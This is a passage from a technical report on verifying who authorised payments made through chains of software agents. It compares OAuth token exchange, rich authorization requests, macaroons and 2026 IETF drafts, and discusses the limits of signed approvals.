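Each scheme works when it is the only one using the key. Kelsey, Schneier and Wagner (1998), in *Protocol Interactions and the Chosen Protocol Attack*, showed that for any existing protocol, however strong it is alone, someone can write a new protocol that uses the same keys and defeats it. It is less clear how often this happens by accident. In a message that Keromytis (1997) quoted on a cryptography mailing list, Kelsey wrote that he had struggled to find real cases, though workshop participants then gave him several. According to *Protocols*, international standards for signatures and authentication once contained a fault of this kind.

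The treasurer would be at risk if a device used the same key to log in to websites and to sign approvals. The signed message therefore needs an eighth field that states its purpose, such as "payment approval, version 1", and the server has to check it. A label outside the signature would not help, because anyone could change it.

### When tags make it safe to combine protocols

Cortier and Delaune (2008), in *Safely composing security protocols*, worked out when such a label is enough. Write {x}B for x encrypted so that only B can read it, and take two very simple protocols:

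- P1: A sends B the message {s}B, where s is a secret.
- P2: A sends B the message {N}B, where N is a new random number, and B sends back N unencrypted.

P1 keeps s secret when it runs alone. If B also runs P2, someone can resend {s}B to B as a P2 message, and B will decrypt it and send back s. Putting the protocol's number inside the encryption prevents this. The messages become {1, s}B and {2, N}B, and B answers only those that contain a 2, so s stays secret.

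Cortier and Delaune prove that this works in general. If a protocol P has a security property when it runs alone, it keeps the property alongside another protocol Q under these conditions:

- No encrypted, signed or hashed part of P's messages could be mistaken for such a part of Q's. A different tag inside every such part guarantees this.
- Neither protocol reveals a secret long-term key. If Q simply publishes the key that P uses, no tag can help.
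- Neither protocol sends a value in readable form unless it generated that value or received it in readable form. Any protocol that can actually run meets this condition.
- The property concerns P and not Q's messages.

Tagging the treasurer's approvals isn't enough if the same key signs untagged numbers for a login page, because the tagging condition covers both protocols. Using a separate key for approvals is simpler, since messages signed with different keys can't be confused in this way. *Protocols* also calls it dangerous to use a key in more than one application.

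The theorem covers secrecy and several kinds of authentication, but not one-time use, because its logic can't count events in a trace. *Stateful Protocol Composition* (Hess, Mödersheim and Brucker, 2018) proves a related result for protocols that share changeable data, such as a list of used numbers.

Tagging approvals does nothing to guarantee effective refusal, because effective refusal requires a comparison between traces. Secrecy, as Cortier and Delaune define it, is a property of single traces, and means that an attacker never obtains the secret s. Fixing McCullough's counting machines took a much stronger change than tagging.

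Canetti's universal composability compares a protocol with an ideal functionality, which *Simulation based security in the applied pi calculus* (Delaune, Kremer and Pereira, 2009) describes as an abstract system that is secure by construction. For approvals, the ideal might be an incorruptible messenger who takes the treasurer's decision to the server exactly once. If no surrounding system can distinguish the protocol from the ideal, engineers can use the protocol wherever the ideal would be safe, without examining each neighbouring protocol. However, the protocol must satisfy a stronger definition of security from the start, and protocols for some common cryptographic tasks can't do so unless the parties first share some trusted setup.

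Proofs of either kind cover only what they model. In 1998, Paulson verified the design of SSL/TLS, which protects web traffic. According to *Protocols*, about one security bug a year has turned up since then, in later features and in implementations.

### A token that records who acts for whom

A company can build much of a signed approval from OAuth, a standard that lets users give a program limited access to their accounts on other services. For example, a user can let the scheduling site Doodle update their Google calendar. Google asks for the user's consent, then gives Doodle an access token, a credential it sends with each request.

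Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an internet standard also known as RFC 8693, let a program trade the token it received for another one before it calls the next service. The new token can identify only the user, in which case the next service can't tell that a program is acting. The standard calls this impersonation. Under delegation, the token identifies both the user and the program. For the contractor's hotel, its main contents could be:

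```json
{
  "sub": "contractor",
  "aud": "finance-payment-server",
  "act": {
    "sub": "travel-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "contractors-assistant" }
  }
}
```

Here "sub" is the person the work is for, "aud" is the intended server, and the outer "act" is the program making the call. The inner "act" is the previous program in the chain of calls. The payment server now has the contractor's name, which the booking company's credential alone didn't include.

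The server can't rely on the whole chain, though. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a May 2026 proposal by Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, notes that earlier actors are "informational only" under RFC 8693, which also doesn't define how to validate the path across several exchanges.

The exchange also does not link the old token closely to the new one. If the contractor's firm cancels the assistant's token, the travel agent's token may keep working until it expires. Short lifetimes limit the damage, and the token in the standard's example lasts one minute. But even a perfect chain shows only who is acting for whom, so it does not include the treasurer.

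### A request that names the amount and payee

OAuth permissions have traditionally been broad, such as "read the user's profile". *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, or RFC 9396 (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell), defines a way to request narrow permissions, such as a transfer of 123.50 euros to Merchant A at a given account. The authorization server, which issues the tokens, shows the user these details, asks for consent, and makes the approved details available to the payment service, which enforces them. The authorization server must refuse any request that contains an unknown type or field, so a request is refused if the client and server disagree about its format.

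A request can still be broader than it looks because, under the standard, an entry covers every combination of the values it lists. An entry with two actions and two kinds of data covers all four combinations. A client that needs only to read contacts and write photos has to send two entries. Similarly, if a payment entry lists two servers, the client could use it at both.

The authorization server ordinarily prompts whoever is at the browser for approval, and in the finance team's case that could be the clerk. The standard also allows these details in a backchannel request, where the client names a user and the authorization server contacts that person directly. The harness could therefore name the treasurer, although the authorization server would still need information on who may approve what.

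The payment server also needs a way to tell a client that its token isn't specific enough. Zehavi, of Raiffeisen Bank International, proposes a standard error for this in the draft *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (2026). In the February 2026 version, the error can include the exact details the client should request next. The payment server could use it to reject a 4,200-dollar call that has only a general token, and return the payee and amount for the treasurer to approve.

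### Macaroons and authority over three hops

A macaroon is a credential whose holder can add restrictions but can't remove them. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, designed it for cloud services. It uses the keyed checksum called an HMAC, which also protects `requestState` in MCP. The server that issues the macaroon has a secret key K and computes a chain:

> c0 = HMAC(K, identifier)
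>
> c1 = HMAC(c0, restriction 1)
>
> c2 = HMAC(c1, restriction 2)

A macaroon's holder passes on the identifier, the restrictions and only the last checksum. The next holder can add a third restriction by computing c3 = HMAC(c2, restriction 3), but removing the second would require c1, which nobody can feasibly compute from c2. When the macaroon comes back, the server recomputes the chain from K, compares the result with the checksum it received, and checks that the request satisfies every restriction. According to *Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials* (López-Alt, 2013), restrictions can cover who may use a macaroon, when, where and for what purpose.

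Suppose the finance team agrees to pay for the contractor's trip and its payment server issues a macaroon:

| Hop | Restrictions added | Largest single payment it now allows |
|---|---|---|
| Payment server to the contractor's assistant | Travel only, 2,500 dollars at most, until 30 April | 2,500 dollars to any travel company |
| Assistant to the travel agent | Hotels only, 1,900 dollars at most, until Friday | 1,900 dollars to any hotel |
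| Travel agent to the booking company's payment program | This hotel's account, exactly 1,850 dollars, within ten minutes | 1,850 dollars to this hotel |

If A0 is the set of payments the first macaroon allows and A1 and A2 are the sets after the next two hops, then A2 ⊆ A1 ⊆ A0. A travel agent that added "3,000 dollars at most" would still be limited to 1,900 dollars, the smallest of 2,500, 1,900 and 3,000. Expiry works the same way. In a version for OAuth tokens that Madden (2024) describes, the earliest expiry time applies.

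This would fill a gap in A2A. Zheng and Zhang note that an agent can delegate powers to a third agent beyond the scope of the original grant, and that the protocol has no mechanism to detect this. OAuth's detailed requests can also be narrowed, but the authorization server has to work out whether a new request covers less than the old one. RFC 9396 has no standard method for this, because "write" includes "read" in some services and not in others. With a macaroon, the server doesn't need to compare requests because it applies every restriction.

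However, the restrictions don't limit copies. The assistant could give 1,900-dollar macaroons to two travel agents, which could then spend a total of 3,800 dollars when the budget is 2,500, so the payment server has to keep a running total for each identifier. A macaroon is also a bearer credential, so anyone with a copy can use it unless a restriction names the user.

The treasurer who agreed to a travel budget did not see the specific hotel booking. If the treasurer wants to approve each payment above 1,000 dollars, the last hop still needs a separate approval for the hotel payment of exactly 1,850 dollars. A macaroon can require this approval because it can contain a restriction that another service, here the approval service, has to confirm.

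None of the three mechanisms supplies all seven fields:

| Field | Token exchange | Detailed authorization request | Macaroon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Broadly, as a scope | Yes | As a restriction |
| Arguments | No | Yes, in full | As restrictions |
| Approver | No | The user who consented | Only through another service |
| Requester | Yes, as the current actor | The client that asked | As a restriction |
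| Intended server | Yes | Yes | The server that holds the key |
| Expiry | Yes | On the token | As a restriction |
| One-time use | Not by default | Not by default | Not by default |

The detailed request, combined with a list of used tokens at the payment server, is the closest fit for the finance team. Macaroons suit long chains better, but Madden notes that they have no standard, and that the library that developers treat as the standard is quirky and not well liked.

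### Two precedents in payments

The European dynamic linking rule, which ties a customer's authentication to one amount and one payee, works with OAuth. The sample payment token in RFC 9396 contains the amount, the payee's account, a value indicating that the user passed European strong authentication, and the user's role as owner of the debited account. The amount and payee's account can be used to check that the approval matches the payment, and the role can be used to check that the approver was entitled to give it.

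The rule has an advantage over most agent systems because the law requires the payment firm to check. The firm also controls the account, so a shop or app in between can't skip the check.

The Agent Payments Protocol is closer to the travel agent's case because the shopping agent itself carries the user's signed mandate to the payment provider. The agent can't create a mandate, though it can lose the one it carries.

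In both precedents, the person who approves is normally the person who pays. A company has to add its own rules about which employee may approve which payment. In the contractor's case, the person who wants the hotel has no authority over the money.

### Standards work in 2026

Several proposals from 2026 are meant to make chains of agents verifiable. All are Internet-Drafts, working documents circulated through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards. None is a standard yet, and a draft expires after about six months unless renewed.

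| Draft | Subject | Date and expiry |
|---|---|---|
| An IETF draft (2026) on actor chains | Keeping the delegation path through token exchanges, including in MCP and A2A systems | April 2026; expired 27 October |
| McGuinness (2026), *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* | A consistent way to represent agents that act for people across organisations | 30 April 2026; this version expired 1 November |
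| Prasad and colleagues, second version | Preserving, extending, disclosing and validating the chain | 15 June 2026; expires 17 December |

Prasad and colleagues, who work at Oracle, JPMorgan Chase, Telefonica and Aryaka, define six profiles that differ in how much of the chain they reveal to a server and in whether the server can verify it or programs only declare it. The choice matters for bookings across companies because the booking company may not want to reveal which agents it uses, while the payment server's operator may want to refuse a request that passed through an unknown agent.

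A verified chain would be good evidence for the requester field, but it would not replace the treasurer's approval. Every agent in the chain can be genuine and properly delegated even if nobody with authority to approve the payment has seen it.

### Limits of a valid signature

The customer who signed for the gold coins produced a valid signature, but saw X only as a string of characters. A digest in an approval is just as unreadable, so the treasurer's device has to receive the arguments themselves, display them, and compute the digest from what it displayed. If the harness sends the device only a digest and its own description of the payment, the treasurer may sign for a different payment from the one described. Even a correct display doesn't show that the treasurer read it.

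Plans also change after the treasurer signs. If the hotel raises its price from 1,850 to 1,910 dollars, the payment server will rightly refuse the old approval, and the treasurer has to sign again. If each of ten payments, and each replacement, has a 20 per cent chance of changing before it goes through, the treasurer will sign 10 / (1 − 0.2) = 12.5 approvals on average. An approval for "up to 2,000 dollars" would still cover the new price, but capped approvals are harder to judge.

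A person can approve a batch of payments with one signature, but still has to read each payment to check it. Since people tend to refuse less often as prompts accumulate, a company should require approval of the exact payment only when it is large or hard to recover, and use approvals up to a spending limit for the rest.

A signature also can't be taken back. If the treasurer changes their mind at 10:20 about an approval that lasts until 11:00, the server will still accept the approval unless it first checks a list of withdrawn ones. With several servers, each needs an up-to-date copy of that list. Shorter lifetimes reduce the problem but lead to more approval prompts when agents work slowly.

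The largest limit of signed approvals is that every server has to check them. A payment server that doesn't support them will ignore the extra field and pay whether or not there is a signature. A server that does check them must also refuse large payments with no approval attached, or a bridge that drops the field will remove the requirement.

Bank cards show how hard it is to get every party to check. Anderson's slides describe a 2010 attack on chip cards that got around the PIN. The shop's terminal, the shop's bank or the cardholder's bank could in theory have blocked it, but Anderson concludes that the cardholder's bank may have to do it, because the shop's bank has little incentive. Barclays introduced a fix in July 2010 and removed it that December, possibly because it blocked too many genuine payments.
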